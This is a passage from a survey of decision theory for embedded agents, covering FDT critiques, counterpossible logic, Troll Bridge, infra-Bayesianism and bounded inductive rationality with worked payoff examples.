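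A long series of cases connects such a predictor to a full simulation, with the process gradually becoming more like an agent making a prediction. MacAskill argues that FDT must switch from two boxes to one somewhere in the series, so that a tiny physical change reverses its advice. EDT also switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so a reversal alone isn't strange, but it would be strange for the prediction's dependence on the agent's decision to appear all at once. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens this dependence without removing it, which suggests that dependence comes in degrees, but they give no way to measure it.

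MacAskill's deepest objection uses two calculators, an ordinary one and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly where the first shows none. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it means "positive", both calculators compute the same thing. MacAskill thinks that nothing physical settles which reading is right, so there is no fact about whether they run the same algorithm.

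An FDT agent could sidestep this example. Each display determines the other whichever reading is correct, so the graph can include an arrow that flips the sign. But on most accounts of computation, a physical process performs any computation whose steps one can match with its states, and with enough ingenuity one can match a great many computations. MacAskill imagines that some part of the US economy mirrors the FDT algorithm. If the algorithm had returned something else, the economy would also have been different, and the agent would have to consider that when choosing a box.

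Demski replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had meant FDT partly as an umbrella term and had deliberately left it vague. He also thought that the indeterminacy affects other theories, since EDT has serious trouble with agents that are programs and can prove too much about their own actions. The comparison is fair, but it leaves MacAskill's question about FDT unanswered.

### Whether every counterpossible is true

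Philosophers had argued about impossible suppositions for decades, mostly with other aims in mind. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the dispute with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, which is impossible by the methods he was using:

- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.
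- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.

Stalnaker's and David Lewis's analyses make both conditionals true by default. Philosophers call this view vacuism, and Timothy Williamson defends it partly because it keeps the logic of conditionals strong. Vacuism can't guide a choice, because on this view, if the agent's code rules out an action, every claim about that action's payoff is true.

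Daniel Nolan, Francesco Berto and others hold that some counterpossibles are false. Nolan adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and counts a counterpossible as true when its consequent holds in the nearest worlds where its antecedent does. To protect ordinary reasoning, he proposes that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one. This condition doesn't help a program choose, because every world in which the program returns anything other than its actual output is impossible, and the condition doesn't rank impossible worlds against each other.

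In a June 2026 paper, Huang and Wen distinguish impossible worlds that break metaphysical laws but obey classical logic from those where logic itself fails. In the first kind, we can use ordinary logic to work out that if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal, even though gold couldn't have that number. In the second kind, truth values are arbitrary, so "P" can be true while "P or Q" is false. A selection function picks the relevant worlds for each antecedent, and the conditional is true if the consequent holds in all of them. Huang and Wen prove that their logic is sound, complete and decidable.

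The system doesn't settle what would happen if the program that returns "defect" against its copy returned "cooperate" instead. If the truths of arithmetic count as logically necessary, then "the program returns 'cooperate'" is logically impossible, and the basic system requires only that this sentence be true in the selected worlds. A model may select a world where the agent then gets 2, or one where it gets nothing. If arithmetic doesn't count as logic, the selected worlds must obey classical logic, but the system still doesn't determine which arithmetical facts to give up. Because the system is a theory of which inferences are valid and leaves the selection function open, it is consistent with both the right answer and wrong ones.

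A similarity ordering would have to fill that gap. The obvious ordering, which counts changed outputs, does not support FDT. In one impossible world, both programs return "cooperate" and the agent gets 2. In another, the agent's program returns "cooperate", the copy returns "defect", and the agent gets 0. The second world changes fewer outputs, so it counts as nearer to the actual world, and an agent using this ordering would defect, just as under CDT. To support FDT, the ordering must treat a disagreement between copies as a greater departure than a second changed output. It must also specify how much a near-copy changes.

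The change must also be limited. MacAskill says that when he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines different laws of physics and no atoms, since physics depends on arithmetic. Such a world has no boxes to choose between. For an ordering of worlds to be useful for decisions, the closest world would have to differ in the predictor's guess but keep the money, the physics and the agent's other computations the same. The ordering would have to yield probabilities as well as truth values, so that the agent could calculate expected utility. Specifying all this would already require knowing which facts depend on the program's output, which is the information Yudkowsky and Soares ask for in the graph G.

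## 2018–2021: embedded agency and the Troll Bridge argument

The graph that functional decision theory requires must come from somebody who can see the whole problem from outside. Demski and Garrabrant asked what an agent inside the problem could use instead. This changed the question in MIRI's 2014 agenda, which had asked for a procedure that starts from a finished description of the agent and its environment. Whoever writes the five-and-ten problem can plug in one agent, see that it does badly and try another, but only because they have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work". The agent can't make this division by observation, because it never sees how the world would respond to a different agent.

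In 2014 the question was what a changed output would imply for other algorithms, whereas Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can reason about taking action B when it can prove that it will take action A. They consider the possibility that agents invent their counterfactuals and that none are correct, but point out that this wouldn't explain how people choose well. Someone who takes the $10 and imagines taking the $5 may conclude "I'd have to be blind". This absurd prediction is harmless because the person is taking the right bill. But a formal agent can take the $5 while making equally absurd predictions about the $10.

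They also raise a difficulty for UDT that is unrelated to impossible suppositions. Choosing a policy in advance makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. An agent smaller than its world will have to think of new possibilities as it goes, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all the later decisions.

One exchange shows how easily a proposal can assume the division it is supposed to explain. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the forum version of this material, a reader suggested that the agent always keep an infinitely small chance of taking either bill, then look for a proof of how its payoff depends on *p*, its probability of taking the $10. Garrabrant replied with a case in which two identical agents each choose a bill and get nothing if their choices differ. The agent can prove that the two act alike, which makes its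 payoff 5 + 5*p*. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes its payoff 5 − 5*p*. If the agent takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, so does the twin, which makes the second proof correct.

The reader answered that the twin has the same tiny chance of acting differently, so neither agent can prove what the twin will do. That seems right for exact copies. The outcome is less clear for a program that behaves like the agent but has no such chance built in.

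### A bridge that collapses under bad reasoning

By 2018 the chicken rule and exploration were the main defences against spurious counterfactuals. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which both defences work against the agent.

An agent wants to cross a river. There is a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". For an agent that reasons in PA, the dumb reason is that PA is inconsistent, since an inconsistent PA proves everything, including that crossing is a good idea. The payoffs are:

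- 0 if the agent stays off the bridge
- +10 if it crosses and PA is consistent
- −10 if it crosses and PA is inconsistent

The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and stays off the bridge if it can prove nothing. This design handles the five-and-ten problem correctly. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10".

1. Suppose PA proves C, and suppose the agent crosses.
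2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that it pays 0. So PA proves one of these as well as C.
3. Crossing can't have two payoffs, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. It follows vacuously that crossing pays 10, so PA proves that too. PA can verify that this proof exists, and it knows from the code that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
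5. PA has now contradicted itself. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

The agent can also prove that staying off the bridge yields a utility of 0, so it stays off. A program that simply crosses gets a utility of 10, assuming PA is consistent.

The post leaves out step 4, which a reader supplied. Another reader noticed that the post applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which the theorem does not allow in general. The steps above avoid this by dropping the assumption first, as Demski does in a later version of the argument.

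Step 2 depends on the agent's trust in its own logic. The agent acts on its proofs, so if PA has proved that crossing yields −10, the agent can cross only if PA has also proved something incompatible. An agent that could cross despite a proof of C, perhaps because it had crossed safely a hundred times, might cross while PA was consistent, and step 5 would then fail.

A stronger logic helps only against this particular troll. If the agent reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, it immediately proves that crossing yields 10, and it crosses. But if the troll checks the stronger system for inconsistency, the same argument leads the agent not to cross.

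Demski doesn't blame the proof-based agent for refusing to cross, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent and can act only on what it can prove. He objects to its reasoning, because it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain of disaster. It also seems to reason as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

### Agents that can weigh a risk

Demski shows that an evidential agent with probabilities still refuses to cross, even though crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 if the agent thought there was a 1% chance that the bridge would blow up. Its probabilities respect logic, so it gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It also follows a version of the chicken rule, crossing if P(cross) = 0 and staying off if P(not cross) = 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying off if the two utilities are equal.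 The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0.

1. Suppose the agent's logic proves C, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Given C, the expected utility of crossing is −10 wherever it is defined, which is worse than 0. So the agent can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if C is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

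The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross. It would still not cross if the loss were 0.000001 instead of 10, because it assigns the loss probability 1 and so isn't weighing a small risk against a gain of 10.

According to Demski, the argument works even if the agent doesn't know every logical truth, as long as it believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. When a reader objected that a real agent's search is limited, Demski pointed to Critch's version of Löb's theorem but conceded that the argument then needs extra assumptions, since a limited search may miss the proof.

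Exploration doesn't help the agent either, because crossing at random is also a dumb reason to cross. If the troll blows up the bridge during exploration too, the agent again proves that crossing is bad. Demski claims that a logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never choose to cross again. He omits the derivation for this case, so the claim is less well supported than the others.

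### Why the chicken rule doesn't help

The chicken rule blocks the harmful argument in the five-and-ten problem, but the one in Troll Bridge relies on the rule. Once the agent has proved C, only the rule could make it cross, and the troll punishes crossing for that reason.

Demski connects the chicken rule to exploration through a series of small changes. An agent can take an action because it has proved that it won't, because it gives the action probability zero, because the probability is below some small ε, or at random with probability ε. None of these reasons depends on whether the action is good, so one can design a troll to punish the agent for acting on them. But dropping the rule would allow spurious proofs again, and Demski thinks these are much more common than trolls. Eisenstat's example was originally aimed at proof-length counterfactuals, an attempt to generalize the chicken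 rule using proof length.

An agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning logically, keeps crossing the bridge if it starts out optimistic about it. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge each time. Demski doesn't count this as the same problem because the result depends on the agent's starting beliefs, whereas the logical agents refuse to cross regardless of theirs.

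### Whether refusing is a mistake

Some readers thought the agent's refusal to cross was sane. One summarized the proof-based agent's reasoning roughly as follows: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this isn't obviously wrong. He also reported that some supporters of proof-based decision theory think it reasonable for the agent to treat PA's consistency as depending on its action, and so consider the problem unfair.

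His main reply concerned circular reasoning. Suppose a chess player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that poor players would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. Demski considers this a mistake, because we should work out what a move leads to before deciding what it reveals about the player. When pressed, he conceded that it can make sense to expect more bad moves after a move that already looks bad, but not if the move looks bad only because of the bad moves one expects to follow.

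The probabilistic agent is harder to defend than the proof-based one, since it could cross as a calculated risk. Its certainty that the bridge will blow up if it crosses rests on a proof that works only because the agent would act on it. C is true, but since the agent never crosses, C would be true whatever the outcome of crossing. Another reader suggested that the agent's counterfactual is the right one for an observer, who should conclude from seeing this agent step onto the bridge that its reasoning has broken down, and so expect an explosion. The agent is still deciding, so it should consider only what crossing would cause and ignore what crossing would reveal. Demski agreed, but said that explaining how to do this was the problem he was raising.

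One could also build an agent that decides to stop thinking about the bridge. Demski doubts that it could stop at the right moment, because the harmful proof is so short that the agent would have to stop before it had thought enough to trust its decision to stop. Letting it undo its reasoning afterwards creates other problems. Suppose Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has realized that Omega is doing this. An agent that realizes this and then erases the thought no longer knows which action earns the reward, and gets punished.

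Finally, Demski allows that the problem may simply be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that fail it.

### Learned expectations

Demski's own solution rejects the assumption behind step 2, that what an agent expects from an action must agree with what it can prove. He describes the idea in the comments on his post and on Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020). He follows the philosopher Alan Hájek in treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. The agent has an expectation for each action, and the main requirement is that when it takes an action, what it sees must match what it expected. The agent learns these expectations from experience rather than deducing them.

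An agent that has often safely crossed similar bridges expects to get 10 for crossing the troll's bridge, so it might cross even if it had a proof of C, without any inconsistency and without the chicken rule. Step 5 therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't be applied. MIRI's *April 2021 Newsletter* (2021) quotes Demski as having felt for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", provided that some of the mathematics worked out.

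A commenter objected that such an agent could believe it will cross, believe that crossing entails −10, and still expect 10, and asked why anyone should trust it elsewhere if it ignores a conclusive proof here. Demski replied that solving Troll Bridge requires accepting this, since an agent whose expectations fully follow from its proofs always refuses to cross. He added that the agent would never find such a proof, so the conflict is only hypothetical.

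That answer seems good enough for Troll Bridge, but it doesn't solve a problem from 2017. The agent corrects its expectations only for actions it takes, so if it wrongly expects nothing from the $10 bill, it will never discover its mistake. To avoid this, it must explore, which a troll can punish, or be lucky in its starting beliefs. Learning may also give the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. An agent that learns in the way Bell and colleagues studied can't settle on always taking one box.

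### A different program

Taylor thinks no good account of logical counterfactuals can exist, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. She considers two ways to do without them.

Under counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. While deciding, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so it can ask what would follow from each. Once it knows, the conditionals about the other actions become vacuous. This is close to what proof-based agents do, and it has the same trouble with spurious proofs. It is also hard for one agent to judge another's choice this way, because an observer with more computing power may already know what the other agent will do, which makes the conditionals about the alternatives vacuous for the observer.

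Taylor had held this view but came to prefer what she calls policy-dependent source code. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is "A" and then takes action X. Later, it simulates A, confirms that A returns X, and wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. On her account, the robot would have had a different policy and so different code, perhaps "B", which it would have seen when it looked at its code. The imagined world contains no contradiction, because A still returns X there. This also deals with the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. A proof that A takes the $5 has no bearing on a world in which the robot takes the $10, since its code in that world isn't A.

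The drawback is that what the robot sees when it reads its code depends on its whole policy, including actions it has not yet taken. The counterfactual also changes the past, because different code means that the programmers did something different. A commenter pointed out that many programs take Y, so it isn't clear which one B should be. Taylor agreed, and said that in most decision problems it doesn't matter. Another commenter suggested using a copy of A that differs only in returning Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea, but admitted that code with special exceptions may be the kind of stupidity a troll would punish.

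Demski's main objection concerns an agent that repeatedly chooses between left, which has always yielded 10, and right, which yields 5. To evaluate going right, the agent imagines a world in which its code goes right despite everything it has learned. That world may be very different from ours, and going right may yield 100 there. Demski worries that the agent would then go right to avoid evidence that it isn't in the lucky world. He sketches a case, with reasoning he calls loose, in which this keeps happening and the agent can never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine code that maximizes utility choosing the worse path, as logical counterfactuals require. Taylor may be right, but imagining a consistent world can still lead the agent to choose badly.

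### Forgetting what one will do

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong also wants the imagined worlds to be consistent, but he changes what the agent knows. If the agent's knowledge allows only one action, asking what it should do is trivial, so Leong has the agent erase some of its knowledge about itself until several consistent worlds remain, and then choose the best of them.

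Leong's main test case is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor. An agent that sees the million can infer that it takes one box. Leong erases both the agent's decision and what it sees, which leaves two consistent worlds. In one, the agent sees the million and takes one box. In the other, it sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. The agent does better in the first world, so it should take one box.

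In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*, which is highest when *p* = 0. The agent needs neither exploration nor the chicken rule, which Leong regards as a trick for acting as if one had forgotten.

Leong acknowledges that the main difficulty is knowing what to erase. Suppose an agent that takes one box will then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent that takes both will choose between $0 and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it maximizes utility, it can't evaluate either first choice, because the value depends on what it does next. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all three choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, which gives $10,001,000, compared with $1,002,000 for the best policy that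 takes one box.

The problem of the impossible situation partly remains, because we can't say what the predictor does with an agent that would take both boxes without saying how that agent would respond to a full box, which it will never see. Leong handles this by having the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that describes the inconsistent situation.

Leong also doesn't say how to find everything that must change along with the agent. His method replaces the agent's decision function with a similar one that gives a different output, and makes the same replacement in every process linked to it. He hopes to get these links from an ordinary causal model that already identifies the agent, but he leaves open how similar the new function must be. His scheme is informal. He suggests that a problem in which no erasure produces consistent alternatives isn't a decision problem.

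## 2020–2026: learning theories that avoid the counterfactual

Demski wanted agents to learn the consequences of their actions instead of deducing them, but he had no general answer for actions that an agent never takes. Two theories of learning avoid this problem by addressing different questions. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), is a theory of choosing the policy with the best guaranteed result. Bounded inductive rationality, a theory from 2023, evaluates an agent only by the rewards it actually receives. Neither theory defines what would have happened if a fixed program had returned a different output.

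### Beliefs as sets of distributions

A Bayesian learner usually starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of its environment, and its guarantees assume that one of them is true. Kosoy and Appel point out that an agent inside its world can't rely on this assumption. The world contains the agent itself and possibly more complex agents, so a complete description would be too hard for the agent to compute. They therefore let a hypothesis state only some property of the world, for example that every other bit the agent sees is 0.

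Such a hypothesis amounts to the set of all probability distributions with that property. The agent rates each policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, and picks the policy with the highest rating. If the world has the property, the agent's expected utility is at least that rating.

The difficulty is to learn from observations without abandoning a good plan. In Kosoy and Appel's example, the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and it has no probabilities for them. In Copy, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but when the coin lands heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Its two most promising plans do as follows:

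| Plan | Average in Copy | Average in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should always say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent now considers only the rewards still available, saying "heads" or "tails" yields 1 or 0 depending on the environment. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

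Kosoy and Appel's solution is to store a number with each environment, equal to the expected utility from the branch that didn't happen. An agent that would have said "tails" on tails stores 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads. On heads, it adds these to half of each reward, gets the figures in the table again, and says "tails". The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley had long worked with sets of probability distributions, which Levi named credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies the stored number as what infra-Bayesian beliefs add to credal sets.

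In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), Kosoy and Appel prove that this update is dynamically consistent, so the agent's earlier self never disagrees with its later choices. However, the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in every other branch. They admit that real agents don't know their whole policy and describe the requirement as a theoretical gold standard.

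### Newcomb's problem as a set of ordinary worlds

The environments in this theory respond to what the agent does, but Newcomb's predictor responds to its policy. Kosoy and Appel get around this by replacing the predictor with a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction it might have made. They add a rule that if the agent ever acts against the prediction built into its environment, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives an infinite reward. In Newcomb's problem, this gives:

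| Policy | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without the Nirvana rule, the worst case would be $0 for one-boxing, when the predictor expected two-boxing, and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes. The rule makes wrong predictions so good for the agent that they are never the worst case.

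Kosoy and Appel's page now has a note that the infinite reward, which looks like a hack, follows from the mathematics when it is put in its most elegant form. The page also recommends a newer introduction, Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. One part of it, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, does without the infinite reward. In it, the probabilities in a belief may add up to less than 1, and the missing probability is that of a logical contradiction. An agent produces a contradiction when it acts against the prediction in its environment. The agent tries to minimize a loss between 0 and 1, and missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction counts the same as the best possible outcome.

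Counterfactual mugging shows how this works with finite numbers. If the predictor correctly expects the agent to pay, the agent averages the usual $4,950. If the predictor wrongly expects a refusal, the agent gets nothing half the time. The other half, Omega asks for $100 and the agent pays, which contradicts the prediction and counts as $10,000, for an average of $5,000. The worst case for an agent that pays is therefore $4,950, compared with $0 for one that refuses, so the theory recommends paying. It also recommends refusing to pay in the blackmail case with the letter, where EDT pays.

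### Predictions that the agent can't refute

The coding relies on wrong predictions being exposed. Consider the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Suppose the agent plans to take one box if it sees the million and both boxes if it doesn't. In one of the environments in the set, the prediction is that the agent will take both boxes whatever it sees. The million is therefore missing, and the agent takes both boxes as predicted and gets $1,000. Because it never sees a full box, it can't contradict the prediction. Its plan has the same worst case as always taking both boxes, so the two policies are equally good under the theory.

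*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls the condition that fails here pseudocausality. Suppose a distribution over courses of events is possible under one policy, and a second policy prescribes the same actions in every situation that has nonzero probability under that distribution. Pseudocausality requires the distribution to be possible under the second policy too. An agent that always takes both boxes can find the million missing and take both. The better policy also prescribes taking both boxes when the million is missing, but a perfect predictor would never put an agent with that policy in that situation.

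Perfect predictors cause no trouble when the agent prevents a bad situation by being willing to make it worse, as when it refuses a blackmailer, but they do when the agent must make a good situation worse to bring it about, as when it leaves $1,000 next to a visible million. By this test, the ordinary Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, Death in Damascus and the blackmail letter are all pseudocausal.

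The transparent version also becomes pseudocausal if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, since an agent it expects to take both boxes will then occasionally see the million. Any chance of this is enough with an infinite reward, but a single round may not be enough with the bounded version. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time and wrongly expects the agent always to take both boxes. The agent gets $1,000 in 99% of cases and a contradiction, which counts as $1,001,000, in the other 1%. That averages $11,000, the same as an agent that always takes both boxes gets.

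Repetition breaks the tie, because a contradiction ends the game and the agent suffers no loss in any later round. After 500 such wrong predictions, the probability that no contradiction has occurred is under 1%, so the worst case can include only a limited number of them. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* states a general theorem that, for pseudocausal problems, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee under the coding approaches the lowest loss possible in the original problem as the agent gives more weight to distant rounds.

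Kosoy and Appel must extend the theory to also handle perfect predictors. One way is to treat the agent's chance of refuting the prediction as infinitely small instead of zero. Another is to drop the ordinary environments and define the belief directly over the possible outcomes of each policy. They prove that the extended agent picks the policy with the best worst case across any suitable set of environments that depend on its policy. If the set contains only one environment, the agent does exactly what UDT does.

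"Suitable" means that choices in the distant future have little effect on the present. Omega can fill the box on the condition that it expects one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but the condition can't be that it expects one-boxing forever. The 2020 version of the theory also leaves out problems in which the agent forgets its past actions. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. That is roughly right if one accepts the extension and the way the theory represents each problem.

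### What the agent can learn

Kosoy and Appel call their treatment of these problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent starts with the right hypothesis. The five-and-ten problem, for example, is trivial for an agent that already believes the $10 bill pays 10. The more interesting question is whether an agent with many hypotheses would learn the right one by facing a problem repeatedly.

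Learning theorists measure this by regret, which here means the gap between the best worst case any policy could have under the true hypothesis and the worst case of the agent's policy. A set of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes regret approach zero under every hypothesis in the set as the agent becomes more patient. Kosoy and Appel prove that if a set is learnable, an agent that starts with some weight on each hypothesis and chooses optimally will learn it. So if an agent's hypotheses include the coded Newcomb's problem, its regret when facing that problem can approach zero only if it ends up taking one box.

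Later papers prove how fast regret can shrink in simpler settings. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options, where each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to an option instead of a single one. In one special case, the total regret over *N* rounds is at most about *D*²√*N*, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *D* is the dimension of the problem, so the average regret per round shrinks at least as fast as about 1/√*N*. Other methods were already known to achieve *D*√*N* in that case, so the bound for Kosoy's more general method is larger by a factor of about *D*. Kosoy left open when such a learner can run efficiently.

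*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends this work to decisions made in sequence. Its hypotheses may constrain the results of only one recommended action in each situation, for instance by setting a lower bound on the average of the reward plus some function of the next state. They can leave the results of every other action open, so a hypothesis can be useful without assigning a definite value to each alternative.

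*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses efficiency and notes that competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight, the usual standard against an adversary. The difference can be large. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a safe option pays 0.4 and a risky one pays anything between 0.3 and 0.9. A learner that always takes the safe option has no regret by the first standard, even if the risky option would have paid 0.8 every time.

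An agent that plans for the worst may therefore give up a great deal when nobody is working against it. Kosoy and Appel reply that planning for the worst case allows a guarantee, because the agent gets at least the promised amount whenever the world has the property in question. If one of the agent's hypotheses is that nothing it does matters, that hypothesis doesn't affect its choice of policy. The agent weights its hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each, so this one adds the same amount to the value of every policy.

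### Whether the coding contains the answer

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation: Realizability and Decision Theory*, an introductory post, objected that the agent in Newcomb's problem is just an evidential agent that gives no credence to the predictor being wrong, "disguised by the 'Nirvana trick.'" The reply was that this is true for Newcomb's problem but not in general, since an evidential agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

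Any coding that rules out mismatches between policy and prediction leads to one-boxing, so the result doesn't depend on pessimism either. An optimist that judged each policy by its best case would also take one box if acting against the prediction led to an infinite punishment, because one-boxing would still be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

This suggests a deeper objection. To write down the set of environments, somebody has to specify what happens under each policy when the predictor is right. In Newcomb's problem, the story provides this. For an opponent whose code merely resembles the agent's, Dai left it to a mathematical intuition module, and Yudkowsky and Soares left it to their graph. Infra-Bayesianism has a better answer, since its agent can consider many such specifications and learn from repeated play which hold. But it doesn't derive any of them from the agent's source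 code, so it can't determine what a program that runs only once should expect from a different output.

### Judging an agent by what it does

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems. In each, it chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

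The 2023 theory is motivated by an offer that makes standard decision theory contradict itself. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option and 0 if it doesn't. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice. If it were going to take the certain 0.5, the other option would be worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it were going to take the other option, that option would be worth 0, so it should take the 0.5. In the 2023 theory, the contradiction disappears because the value of 1 never enters the calculation. The agent gets 0 whenever it takes the other option, so it learns to take the 0.5.

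In each round, the agent also states an estimate of the reward it will get. A hypothesis works the same way, recommending an option and promising a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. It has grounds for rejecting hypotheses. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. Over these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

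The main theorem is that such agents exist and need only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they consider. The proof constructs an agent that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than the money it has. The winner decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps breaking its promises goes broke. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n* for the *i*th hypothesis. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its reward in the long run.

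The agent must be slower than its hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would always reject the recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis. Like the agents Kosoy and Appel had in mind, this one is too complex to appear among its own hypotheses.

### The $10 bill again

A second theorem covers options with a guaranteed payoff. If, in each decision problem, the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least some known amount when taken, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those amounts.

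This solves the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent gets 1 every time it tests the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1", so it can reject that hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always 1. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be 1, so it must take the $10 nearly all the time.

Garrabrant's rich trader held down the estimate for the $10 with bets that were never settled, but an auction offers no way to bet against an option. A hypothesis that favours the $5 can beat the one that favours the $10 only by promising more, and it then loses money whenever it wins the auction.

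The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Suppose "take the $5 and expect 0.5" is first on the list and "take the $10 and expect 1" is tenth, with the allowances from the example above. The tenth hypothesis must save more than 0.5 before it can win, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds. After its first win it has more than 1 and can win every round. A better choice of allowances would speed this up, but some hypotheses will always be far down the list.

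Promises are necessary because an agent that only compared past rewards could test its hypotheses unfairly. Suppose an agent is offered sets of numbers and receives whichever number it picks. It tests "take the largest" when the choice is between 0.2 and 0.4, and "take the smallest number above one half" when the choice is between 0.6 and 0.9. It gets 0.4 from the first rule and 0.6 from the second, so the worse rule looks better. If the hypotheses make promises, "take the largest" can promise 0.9 when the choice is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent has to test it there.

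By the same theorem, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem as long as one-boxing pays whenever the agent does it, including the rounds in which it does so only as a test. A predictor that can run the auction itself will foresee those tests. One that can't, like the predictor that defeated exploring agents in 2017, would leave the box empty during some of them, so the theorem would not apply.

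Oesterheld and colleagues also use a version of Newcomb's problem to argue against the standard requirement that a learner minimize regret over untaken actions. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box. One-boxing is worth 1/4 + *p*/2, and two-boxing is worth *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes one box gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, since two-boxing would have given it 1. An agent that always takes both boxes has no regret but gets only 0.25. Infra-Bayesian regret avoids this problem because it compares whole policies, and always taking one box is the best policy.

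### Copies, strangers and longer plans

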